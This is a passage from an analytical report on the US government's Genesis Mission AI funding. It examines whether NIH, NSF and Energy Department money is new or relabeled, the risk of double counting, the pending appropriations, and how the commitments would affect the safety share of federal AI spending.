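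Some of the existing money looks like pure relabeling. NIH described its $1.2 billion as "aligned with" six challenges in biology and medicine. Any grant it obligated before the White House announced the mission's new challenges in July is very unlikely to have been a response to them, although NIH may have known about them in advance. At NSF, researchers with proposals that suit Genesis apply through existing programs, and winners can also seek computing resources from the mission. That could change what some of them do, so it is closer to changing the money's purpose than to relabeling it.

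The Energy Department's awards have the strongest case for being new activity. The department opened a competition in March 2026 and chose 278 projects. But the money could be counted twice, because the department had already announced $293 million for the competition that spring. A further $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories, dates from December 2025, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

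The new awards may also displace other research. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), a former White House science official welcomes the competition but notes that the same administration proposed cutting NSF by 55%. That would have reduced NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in one year, a cut almost as large as all the funding announced for Genesis over several years. House members suspected that the shift had already begun, and at the July hearing they cited a press report that about $1.5 billion of NSF's money was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios referred them to NSF.

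Four months later, Congress had still not approved the planned money. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported on November 23 that both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work at the department. If the original $300 million covered the same work, that would be an increase of up to $168 million. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. SCSP has warned that stopgap laws make it harder to see where AI money goes, particularly at the program level.

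None of this is safety funding, and much of it isn't capability research in the usual sense. A team that uses AI to look for cancer drugs may not make AI itself more powerful. Kratsios told Congress that the work would "advance the capabilities of American AI itself", so some of it counts as capability research, but nobody has published a figure for that part.

Adding the whole $5 billion to the federal AI total for 2025 would give about $9.2 billion. A hypothetical safety budget of $84 million would then fall from 2% of the total to 0.9%, even though the budget itself had not changed. But NIH, NSF and the Defense Department already report their AI research in the federal total, so this sum would count part of the $5 billion twice. It would also add several years of commitments to one year of spending. The commitments are best left out of the ratio until agencies publish actual figures for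 2026 and 2027.
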